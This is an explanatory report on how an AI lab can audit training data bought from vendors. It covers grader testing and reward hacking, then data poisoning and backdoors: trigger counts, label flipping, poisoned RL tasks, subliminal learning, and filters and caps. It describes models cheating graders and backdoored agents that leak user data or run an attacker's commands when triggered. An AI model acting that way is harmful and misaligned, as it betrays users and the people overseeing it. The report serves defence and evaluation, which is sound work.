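The choice of gold tasks matters as well. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), a study of whether AI models can spot content that conflicts with people's values, each set of 50 items included 10 that were almost certainly inappropriate. The researchers accepted the work in a language if its reviewers marked more than 95% of these items inappropriate. A reviewer who marked everything inappropriate would also have passed, so a better set would include some items that are clearly fine.

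Sometimes the gold answer is wrong. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reading the cases where an answer differs from the gold label, because the labeler may have made a mistake or the instructions may be unclear. If ten good contributors all miss the same gold task, the lab should check its own answer before blaming them.

The lab can also use gold tasks to estimate the recognition rate in the sampling calculation. It can plant 30 examples with known faults among those its reviewers read. If the reviewers find only three, the rate is about one in ten, and a clean sample of 500 is very weak evidence that the delivery is sound.

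### When two reviewers agree

Labs often have two people independently review the same tasks, then report how often the two agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pick their few rejections at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict.

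Suppose two reviewers agree on 90 of 100 tasks, and each accepts 85. By chance, both would accept 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of tasks and both would reject 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so chance agreement, p_e, is 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 - 0.745) / (1 - 0.745), or about 0.61. If each had accepted only 50 tasks, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The lower figure reflects a real weakness in the reviewers' agreement about which tasks to reject. Both accepted 80 tasks, both rejected 10, and they disagreed about the other 10, so they agreed on only half of the 20 tasks that at least one of them rejected.

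Kappa can also fall simply because there is little to reject. In a human audit for *RSI-Prime* (2026), a study of training models to train other models, reviewers accepted 398 of 400 labels of one type. These labels had the highest raw agreement in the audit but a lower kappa, because almost all the judgments were the same. A lab should ask for the counts as well as the kappa.

Checkers can also agree and be wrong. If the lab's instructions give an outdated billing code, two careful clerks will both accept letters that use it, and their kappa could be 1. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used AI systems to look for faults in 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well AI agents use a computer's command line. Two leading coding assistants agreed well on what was wrong with each task, with a kappa of 0.80. But people finally decided to repair 28 tasks,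 and 43% of the AI flags were on other tasks, while eight of the 28 had not been flagged. Even this comparison favours the AI, because it had helped to choose the repairs.

### What careful reviewers missed in SWE-bench Verified

Many faults can survive a careful review, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Each of its tasks is a real problem from an open-source Python project, and hidden tests grade the solution. RL coding environments have the same parts, so they can fail in the same ways.

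In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from an earlier version of a benchmark. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded any task in which even one of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The 500 tasks in the final benchmark came from those that passed, so they had met a stricter standard than many buyers would apply.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported serious faults in 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%). At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for unrequested features.

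OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, which often happens when a test rejects correct answers. The 59.4% therefore does not apply to all 500 tasks. If the other 362 were all sound, the overall rate would be about 16%, but OpenAI did not inspect them in this audit. Choosing tasks that a model fails also tends to miss graders that accept wrong answers, because a wrong answer that passes is counted as a success.

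OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one task's instructions specified a single space, but its hidden test required two.

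### Solving the tasks blind

Someone who reads an instruction alongside its reference solution can easily miss that the instruction is incomplete, because the solution fills the gap. In a blind solve, an expert attempts the task with only what the model will see, and the grader scores the result. If the grader rejects a good answer, either the instruction or the grader is flawed.

When staff at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they kept a changed instruction only if a second engineer, working from it alone, could write a solution that passed the hidden tests. That engineer had seen neither the original task nor its solution (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). In one task, the instructions said to use an app's folder name, `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. After the team added that the ending should be removed, all five AI systems they tried solved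 the task, which none had solved before.

In the repair, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours of expert time per task. The project as a whole changed 391 tasks and discarded 89. The lab could have experts solve 30 of Birch's tasks blind. If one in ten tasks is unsolvable as written, the 30 have about a 96% chance of including at least one.

### Testing the grader

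A blind solve shows whether a grader accepts a good answer, but the lab also needs to know whether the grader rejects bad ones. A model that earns a high score without doing the task is reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important sign of quality. One researcher called this resistance "the minimum", and a founder said achieving it took "many many iterations".

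The easiest test is to submit the reference solution, which must pass, and an empty answer, which must fail. Dan and colleagues did this for all 642 tasks in their repaired benchmark. A blank letter should get no points on a Birch task.

The next step is to have a capable AI model try to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three models asked to find shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks could pass 22% of them without solving them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a solution that behaved differently from the reference. An older Claude model found such solutions for 22.4% of the tasks, and a newer one for 57.8%.

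The higher figure comes from attacks in which the model saw part of the reference solution. Without it, the rate was 32.0%. A solution that differs from the reference also isn't always wrong. With the reference visible, only 21.8% of tasks had solutions that differed on a case the task described. But the gap between the two models suggests that a grader that was secure last year may not be secure now, so the lab should attack each delivery with its strongest model.

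Rajan also looked at training data that developers had selected because it passed its tests. Of 873 examples used to train one open coding model, 6.9% were wrong fixes. The rate was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. AI models gave all the final verdicts, so these rates are less certain than a count by human experts would be. They are also far below the attack rates, probably because most of these fixes were honest attempts.

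Repairs and AI reviewers need checking too. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block wrong solutions, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the reference solution. An AI judge then decided which tests blocked the wrong solutions, but running the code showed that 30 of 61 such verdicts were mistaken. Even after SWE-Bench Pro's 404-hour repair, Rajan found wrong solutions that passed in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. The lab shouldn't rely on a model's opinion when running the code can settle the question.

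Running code can't settle whether a billing appeal is persuasive, so a model scores it against a rubric. The lab can test this scoring by spoiling a good letter in known ways, such as changing the policy number or arguing for the wrong operation, and checking that the score falls. Rajan did something similar with 40 scientific tasks, corrupting correct results and resubmitting them. Five of the 40 graders accepted results that were clearly wrong.

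An environment can also expose the answers to its own tasks. Dan and colleagues found that a model had copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks. When they blocked the site, the model still passed only 237 of them. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model developer's account of its own training, describes removing the parts of a project's history that contain the fix, blocking attempts to look up solutions, and excluding confirmed cheating from the training data.

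These checks need repeating because environments can break while stored on a server. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 faulty tasks, 43% of which had a problem caused by a change outside the task, such as a new version of a software package. Rerunning the reference solution before each training run would catch many such failures.

### Pass rates

A model learns little or nothing from even a sound task if it always passes or always fails, because reinforcement learning depends on differences between successful and failed attempts. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

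The lab has to measure a task's difficulty on its own model, because a task that is too hard for a vendor's small test model may be too easy for the lab's. If the lab's model has a true pass rate of 2% on a task, it has about a 27% chance of failing all of 64 attempts and about an 8% chance of failing all of 128. Discarding every task with no success in 64 attempts would therefore throw away some useful ones.

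A pass rate of zero can also mean that the task is impossible. If an expert solves it blind, the lab can keep it for a stronger model. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested including some tasks with a 0% pass rate, because they may become learnable as training progresses. The time limit is also worth checking, since more than half of the failed attempts in the repaired Terminal-Bench ran out of time. Buchanan and colleagues set time and memory limits to at least about 1.5 times what the reference solution needed.

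High pass rates need a different check. If a model suddenly passes 90% of the tasks in a batch that experts found difficult, someone should read the passing attempts to see whether the model actually solved the tasks.

### Training with and without the batch

The last check is an ablation, in which the lab trains one copy of a small model with the batch and another without it, then compares the two. The second copy should get an equal amount of data the lab already trusts, because almost any extra training could improve a weak model. zkwentz and colleagues propose a run of about 500 training steps to show whether a model can learn from an environment at all.

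The result needs a margin of error. If each copy attempts 480 tasks and solves about 20%, a gap of less than about five percentage points could easily be due to chance. The lab can reduce this uncertainty by training several copies of each kind and comparing their results task by task.

The lab should also choose the test tasks itself. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai accuses large vendors of creating unrealistic tests and then selling data that raises scores on them. This is one industry adviser's opinion, but a private test is an easy way to avoid the problem.

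An ablation measures the average effect of a batch, so it can miss rare faults. The 100 bad demonstrations in the earlier example are 0.2% of the delivery, and a model could improve overall while still learning something harmful from them. A small model may also fail every attempt at tasks that would teach a larger model a lot.

### Deciding what to do

The lab can accept the delivery, send it back for rework, reject it or stop using the vendor. The contract should specify which tests a delivery must pass and how much time the lab has to run them, because the vendor will otherwise argue that it delivered what the lab ordered.

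If the lab accepts a bad Birch task, it wastes the $1,200 it paid and about $2,400 of computing. If 12% of a delivery is bad, its 30 bad tasks would waste $108,000. Faulty tasks can also teach the wrong behaviour. Latent Space's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* describes a simulated sales system that sometimes shows old customer records. A model that acts sensibly on those records gets a low score, so it learns to avoid the correct way of working. Labs can also multiply a fault by reworking the data they buy. According to 硅星人Pro, a lab that buys 100,000 examples may turn them into 300,000.

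It can make sense to read every task when tasks are this expensive. An expert who charges $150 an hour and needs two hours per task costs $300 a task. When 12% of tasks are bad, a full check pays for itself if the expert catches at least 70% of the bad ones and Birch refunds or replaces those. Preference comparisons are far cheaper, so checking a sample of them usually has to be enough.

If the lab wrongly rejected the delivery, it would lose 220 good tasks and have to wait for replacements. Birch has five months' cash and might not survive losing a $300,000 payment. Its contributors could also lose pay for good work.

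Rework is the best choice when reviewers can describe the fault and the vendor can fix it, as with a missing requirement in the instructions. The lab should then draw a new random sample, because the vendor may have fixed only the tasks that reviewers complained about. The lab should also limit the number of attempts. A delivery that is 20% bad has a 28% chance of passing the eight-in-50 rule, so a vendor that resubmitted it unchanged would have about a 63% chance of passing within three tries.

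Rejection makes more sense when the faults have no common cause, or when fixing them would take as long as starting again. If a single example looks deliberately planted, the lab should hold the whole delivery and read everything by the same contributor, even if the overall error rate is low.

Dropping the vendor, Birch, is the hardest decision to reverse, since a replacement needs vetting, a contract and a pilot before it can deliver. The lab should first find out who wrote the bad tasks. If three people wrote 60 of the 75 bad tasks, Birch can remove those three and check their earlier work. But if Birch padded the end of the order, or changed contributor numbers to hide who did the work, the lab should drop it, because the lab's checks depend on records that Birch supplies.

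## How poisoned examples change a model

The faulty tasks in Birch's delivery were accidents. Someone could also deliberately write tasks that change the lab's model, and since 2023 researchers have measured how many such examples it takes. Most of their experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour the model learns to produce when its input contains a trigger. A billing assistant with a backdoor might write sound appeals but send a patient's records to an outside address whenever a letter contains a certain reference number. The lab's tests are unlikely to include that number, so the model would pass them.

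### Who could plant the examples

Contractors have the least power. They write their own tasks, including the reference solutions and graders, but reviewers read the work and may change or discard it. Contractors often don't know which lab is buying, and each usually writes only a small part of an order.

An employee of the vendor can edit other people's tasks, even after the last review. They may also be able to change the edit histories and contributor numbers that the lab would later use to find the culprit. An intruder who steals that employee's password can do the same until they lose access.

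The author of a public dataset controls every example in it and can upload a new version after others have checked the old one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, identifies crowdsourced and community data as an opening for attackers because it is hard for developers to vet.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes another possible attacker, a website owner who never deals with the lab or the vendor. Developers often have a strong model carry out tasks on websites, then train a cheaper model on the records. If a site's owner hides instructions in a page and the strong model follows them, its bad actions go into the training data as demonstrations.

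None of these attackers runs the training. The attacker in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) is a third-party data provider who can supply a small part of the fine-tuning data, but can't change the model's design, the training code or its settings, or see what users later type. Boisvert and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the format of the agent's actions, which is often public.

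### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether large models are safer from poisoning. Until recently, most researchers described poisoning by the share of the data an attacker controls. If that share is what matters, large models should be safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

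The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and dataset. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data for each combination and trained every version three times with different random seeds.

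The poisoned documents trained the models in a simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but the attack did not work with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. This is probably because the trigger appeared only in the poisoned documents, so the clean text never taught the model to continue normally after it.

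Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the models kept refusing, and they did about as well on standard tests as models trained without poison. Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

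This means that a vendor's share of a lab's training data is a poor guide to the harm the vendor could do. Birch's 2,000 tasks might be a tiny part of that data, but the lab can't rely on the rest to dilute their effect.

### What the count leaves out

The figure of 250 is a number of pretraining documents, so it isn't a threshold for purchased examples. It also applies to only one easy behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested only gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with harmful requests, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. Their largest model was also small by the standards of 2026.

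They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic fine-tuning. When they taught a model to switch to German and then kept training it on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that varied between runs. They say attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the feasibility of this is "less well studied".

Later work has narrowed two of these gaps. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. When the trigger appeared, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack sometimes worked even when the poison was 0.0005% of the text, about three times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter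 model's training data.

A backdoor can involve a harmful action and can survive clean fine-tuning, at least in small models. Zhang poisoned the pretraining data, but labs normally add purchased examples later, which leaves less training afterwards that might remove a backdoor. A lab could, however, add more clean training.

Boisvert and colleagues planted their backdoors during fine-tuning. They trained agents to handle customer service for a simulated shop or to use websites. A small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak users' confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. The agents still did their normal work well. The researchers poisoned 200 of about 4,000 shop records (5%) in the version with hostile web content, and 1,242 of about 54,000 records (2.3%) in the larger web experiment. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters,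 but the data closely resembles what vendors sell. Microsoft's security researchers warn in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets can also lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Poisoned preference ratings

A contributor who only chooses between two answers can do less damage than one who writes them. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who puts a secret word in some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the word was present. But the language model trained with the reward model didn't reliably learn the backdoor until about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

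The extra step of training a reward model therefore gave some protection. Poisoning 5% of an order of 100,000 comparisons, or 5,000 of them, would probably take many dishonest contributors or one person with access to the finished file. PoisonBench, a 2024 test of 21 models by Fu, Sharma and colleagues, found that larger models weren't reliably more resistant. The damage grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoned share, so each doubling of the share added a similar amount of damage.

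Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) works out what an attacker could achieve against DPO by flipping labels, so that the worse answer is marked as the better one. The theory covers a simplified class of models, for which the mathematics is exact.

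During training, each comparison pulls the model's parameters in some direction, and the model settles where the pulls cancel out. Flipping one label changes the total pull by a fixed amount, whatever the model's current parameters are. To make training settle on a target model, the attacker must find flips that together cancel the clean data's pull away from that model. Call the strength of that pull G. One flip changes the pull by at most 2β, where β is a training setting that the lab chooses, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. If G is 40 and β is 0.1, for example, the minimum is 200.

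That is only a lower bound, because the changes also have to point in the right directions, and for some targets no set of flips will work. Yang and colleagues don't give a percentage of the data that an attacker would need, because that percentage depends on the dataset and the target.

The formula suggests that adding honest data makes the attack harder. G is the sum of the pulls of all the comparisons, so doubling a dataset with more comparisons of the same kind roughly doubles the number of flips required. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds new comparisons instead of flipping old ones, and also found that the number of additions needed depends on the size of the existing dataset.

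This result seems to conflict with what Souly and colleagues found because the attackers have different goals. In the theory, the attacker wants to change how the model behaves in general, including on prompts that honest contributors have rated, so the attacker has to outweigh their ratings. In Souly and colleagues' work, the attacker wants to change only what the model does after a trigger, which honest contributors never used. A large body of honest ratings would therefore make it hard for a contractor to make a model favour one brand of billing software in every conversation, but it would probably do much less to stop a backdoor.

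It isn't clear where Rando and Tramèr's 5% fits, since their attack did use a trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoned fine-tuning didn't test how an attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, and often reported only the poisoned share. With a larger dataset, the attack might need the same number of poisoned comparisons rather than 5% of the total, or the reward model might make the share matter after all.

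### Poisoned tasks with sound graders

It would be natural to think that an attacker who wants to poison an RL environment has to tamper with the grader. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, left the graders alone and planted a backdoor with poisoned tasks. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.)

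Researchers added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science problems or 10,000 coding problems, making roughly 2% of the tasks poisoned. They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After poisoned maths training, the models gave harmful answers to 64–76% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 9–25% before training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as models trained on clean tasks, and their maths improved by about as much.

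A buyer's best checks on graders wouldn't catch this. The reference solution would pass, an empty answer would fail, and an ablation would show the expected gain in maths. Graders of this kind check the answer to the problem, and these did so correctly throughout.

One contractor would struggle to write 200 tasks without drawing attention, because they would make up a tenth of the whole order and cost $240,000 at Birch's price of $1,200 each. But an employee or intruder could alter finished tasks instead, and coding or maths problems from public collections cost much less than expert work.

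### Subliminal learning

A careful reader could find signs of all these attacks in the data, even if only a strange phrase or a bad choice between two answers. But some training data can teach a model a behaviour without containing any examples of it.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model (the teacher) to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model (the student) on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

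The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to write, in a pattern that means nothing to people. Training a copy of the same model on these numbers shifts its parameters towards values that produce the pattern, and those parameters also affect what the model says about animals. In a different model, the numbers have no such connection to owls, so the trait usually doesn't pass on.

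This condition limits the danger to a lab whose model is private, because a vendor's other tools are probably built on different models. It gives less protection to a company that fine-tunes an open model, which anyone can download and use as a teacher.

### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) combined subliminal learning with a trigger in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. None of the lists contained a German word. When they fine-tuned the original model on the lists and asked it ordinary questions, it never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael.

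Next, they mixed the same 5,000 lists with clean ones, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The more clean lists they added, the more often the student answered Michael in German. With 100,000 clean lists, it did so 72% of the time. It never answered in German when the prompt gave another name or no name.

A larger dataset also means more training, so the researchers trained a student on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken. It still gave no German answers. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of answers were in German. In a separate test, they kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers peaked at about 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were.

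The effect can also occur without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were 600 requests from Michael to name a bird, each answered with one of 208 obsolete names from a nineteenth-century book. A model trained on these alone sounded like someone from the nineteenth century in about 8% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which other people made the same requests and got names from the book that are still in use, the figure rose to 72%. The experiment used no teacher model, so keeping a model private doesn't necessarily protect its developer from this kind of poisoning.

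A third experiment used examples of reward hacking, and its trigger was an instruction that openly asks for the cheating. Developers sometimes include such an instruction in training so that the model connects cheating with the request and behaves well otherwise. After training on only the cheating examples, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions asked under the instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples were 20% of the data and the rest was clean, the rate reached 15.7%. Both rates after training come from the worst point in each run. The effect was much smaller than in the German experiment.

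The type of clean data mattered a lot. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers made the German disappear, as did removing the names from the prompts. The student needed to see the same kind of task both with and without the trigger.

These were small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and almost all the training adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The researchers made the poisoned data themselves and mostly used one name as the trigger. Nobody has shown the effect in models as large as those the leading labs sell.

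### Why dilution can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression. Every poisoned example contains both a list of numbers to continue and the name Michael, and either could account for the trait. If a student sees only poisoned examples, nothing in the data separates the two. Training tends to make the smallest change to the model that accounts for the trait. The task makes up much more of each example than the name does, so a small change tied to the task is enough, and the student links German to number lists. When someone then asks it for a short story, it answers in English because the prompt has no number list.

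The clean lists rule out that explanation, because they contain the same task without the trait. The name is the only remaining explanation for the difference, and it can appear in any conversation.

In the model, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when an ordinary prompt mentions Michael is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. Tying it to the task is much easier, so a is much smaller than c.

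The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and the last term is 1,500/50 = 30, so L is about 3%. Adding 5,000 clean lists of the same kind reduces the last term to about 0.3 and raises L to about 63%. With 100,000 clean lists, L is about 76%, close to the 72% in the experiment. The researchers chose the constants to show the shape of the curve, so that match isn't a test of the theory. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0, so the last term stays at 30 and L at about 3% however much clean data the lab adds.

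The regression doesn't explain every result. One model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which shouldn't happen according to the formula. The researchers call the formula a simplified hypothesis.

### How this fits with the constant count

The formula shows how Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data made almost no difference, and Clarke and colleagues, who found that it made nearly all the difference, can both be right. As the number of clean examples grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples, so adding more clean data changes very little. With the same constants, this limit is 25% for 500 poisoned examples and about 6% for 100. In the actual experiment, with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen began to learn the trait at about 500 poisoned ones.

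Souly and colleagues probably worked entirely in this flat region. Their pretraining runs contained billions of words of ordinary text without the trigger. In their fine-tuning runs, they matched every harmful request that included the trigger with one that didn't and was answered with a refusal. Even the smallest dataset therefore had the contrast that Clarke's poisoned lists lacked.

Clarke's and Souly's results still differ when poison is very rare. Models adjust their parameters after each small batch of examples, and when Clarke's poison was so rare that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the effect again. Souly's 250 documents were far rarer than that and still worked, perhaps because they showed the gibberish openly, while Clarke's number lists carried only a faint statistical trace of German. No experiment has compared the two kinds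 of poison directly.

Either way, a lab can't confirm that a delivery is safe by training a model on that delivery alone. If Birch's tasks contained something like the poisoned lists, a model trained only on them could look normal, and the backdoor would appear once the lab added good billing tasks from another vendor. This could happen even without an attacker. If Birch puts the same header on every task and its contributors' answers share some habit, the header could become a trigger for that habit.

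### Whether it has happened

No public report seems to describe a deployed model that someone poisoned through a data vendor. In the nearest systematic search, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a full chain of events in which someone plants a dormant instruction in widely used agents, activates it later and causes large-scale damage. Matsuoka found laboratory demonstrations of the parts and real incidents that resembled some of them, but no public case of the whole chain. This doesn't establish whether a vendor has delivered poisoned data, since that could happen without any of the later steps.

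The closest real cases involve the open web. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Some of the chatbots could search the web, so they may have fetched the pages without training on them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme, calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

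The lack of vendor cases is some evidence that crude attacks are rare. More than a billion people use these models, and they would have noticed if someone had made a popular one produce gibberish or insult its users. Attackers may also not bother, because a purchased example can take months to reach a released model, and they can't easily find out whether it survived the vendor's reviewers and the lab's filters. Someone with access to a vendor's systems may do better by stealing the data.

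But the absence of known cases is only weak evidence against careful backdoors. A trigger is meant to hide the behaviour from everyone but the attacker, and a lab that did find a backdoor would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. If attackers had succeeded through vendors ten times, and each case had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 60% chance that none had.

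TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who openly want to spoil the data that models learn from, and the breach at Mercor in March 2026 showed that outsiders can get into a large vendor. Neither the activists' aims nor the breach is evidence that anyone has altered data a lab has bought. A lab deciding how much to spend on prevention has to rely mostly on the experiments, which show that the attack works in small models when researchers control the data. They don't show how often a real contractor or intruder would try it, or how many of the planted examples would get through.

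## Limiting the harm one source can do

A lab that can't reliably spot poisoned examples can still train in a way that limits the damage from one dishonest contributor or one hacked vendor. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) groups the usual defences by stage. Developers clean data and track its origin before training, use more robust methods during training, and filter inputs and outputs once the model is in use. A lab with several suppliers can also compare them and cap how much data it takes from each.

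### What filters catch

Filters work best on crude attacks. If the same odd phrase appears in 400 of one vendor's examples and in nobody else's, a simple count will find it. Careful poison is harder to filter because it looks like ordinary work. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text on a dataset in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned to help extract proprietary data from the trained model. Each program flagged the most unusual 2% of examples. In most set-ups, the programs caught no poisoned examples. The best result was an F1 score of 0.378, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that were correct. Since the number of flags roughly matched the number of poisoned examples, this score implies that the program caught a little over a third of them.

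A filter that catches little more than a third of poisoned examples would leave about 310 out of 500, which is not much help when an attack's success depends on how many remain. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoned data can survive defences applied to the data itself. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Anthropic, October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

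Filtering is more useful against ordinary bad ratings. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 public preference comparisons about safety. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and picked out 32 that were clearly about safety. They scored each comparison by whether the preferred answer showed more of the safe features, and fewer of the unsafe ones, than the rejected answer. Dropping the lowest-scoring comparisons and retraining improved the reward model's results on a safety test. Nobody had poisoned this data, so the result supports using the method to remove mistakes and noise. It is weak evidence that the method would stop an attacker whose trigger is unrelated to those 32 features.

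A lab can also delete whatever marks an example as one vendor's work, such as a header, a project code or an unusual layout. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the prompts in their experiments, the backdoor disappeared. Deleting these marks takes almost no work and also protects against accidental triggers, but it won't remove a trigger that is part of the task.

### Caps on each contributor

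Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, so a cap on the percentage of data each contributor may supply gets weaker as the dataset grows. A 0.1% cap allows one contributor 500 examples in a dataset of 500,000 and 5,000 in a dataset of 5 million. Several of the attacks in the previous section worked with 200 poisoned tasks or records.

A fixed limit is better. If the lab accepts at most 50 examples from each person, an attacker who wants 500 needs ten accounts. The limit has to cover everything that person has ever supplied, through any vendor, because a limit of 50 a month would allow 600 a year. It also depends on the identity checks, because someone who controls 40 accounts could supply 2,000 examples. A limit of 50 is not proven to be safe, since researchers have not found a number below which every backdoor fails.

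Percentage caps still help against an attacker who wants to change a model's general behaviour, because that attacker has to outweigh the legitimate examples. A lab can apply both limits.

Neither limit stops someone inside the vendor. An employee who can edit Birch's finished tasks can alter work by 40 different people, and a vendor-wide cap low enough to prevent this would make the order pointless. Birch's contributors work on the lab's servers, so the lab can save each task as its author submitted it and check for unexplained changes made later.

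### Several sources for the same skill

If Birch and another vendor both supply hospital-billing tasks, the lab can drop either one and still train the model in that skill. It can also compare Birch's tasks with the other vendor's. With three vendors, it can train a small model on each one's tasks and see whether one model behaves differently from the other two. But the lab shouldn't expect another vendor's good tasks to dilute a backdoor in Birch's, because Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples of the same kind can strengthen a backdoor.

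This works only if the sources are independent. The same contractor can sign up with several vendors, vendors subcontract to each other, and two groups of contributors can paste in answers from the same chatbot. A lab that pays three vendors may be getting much of its data from the same few hundred people.

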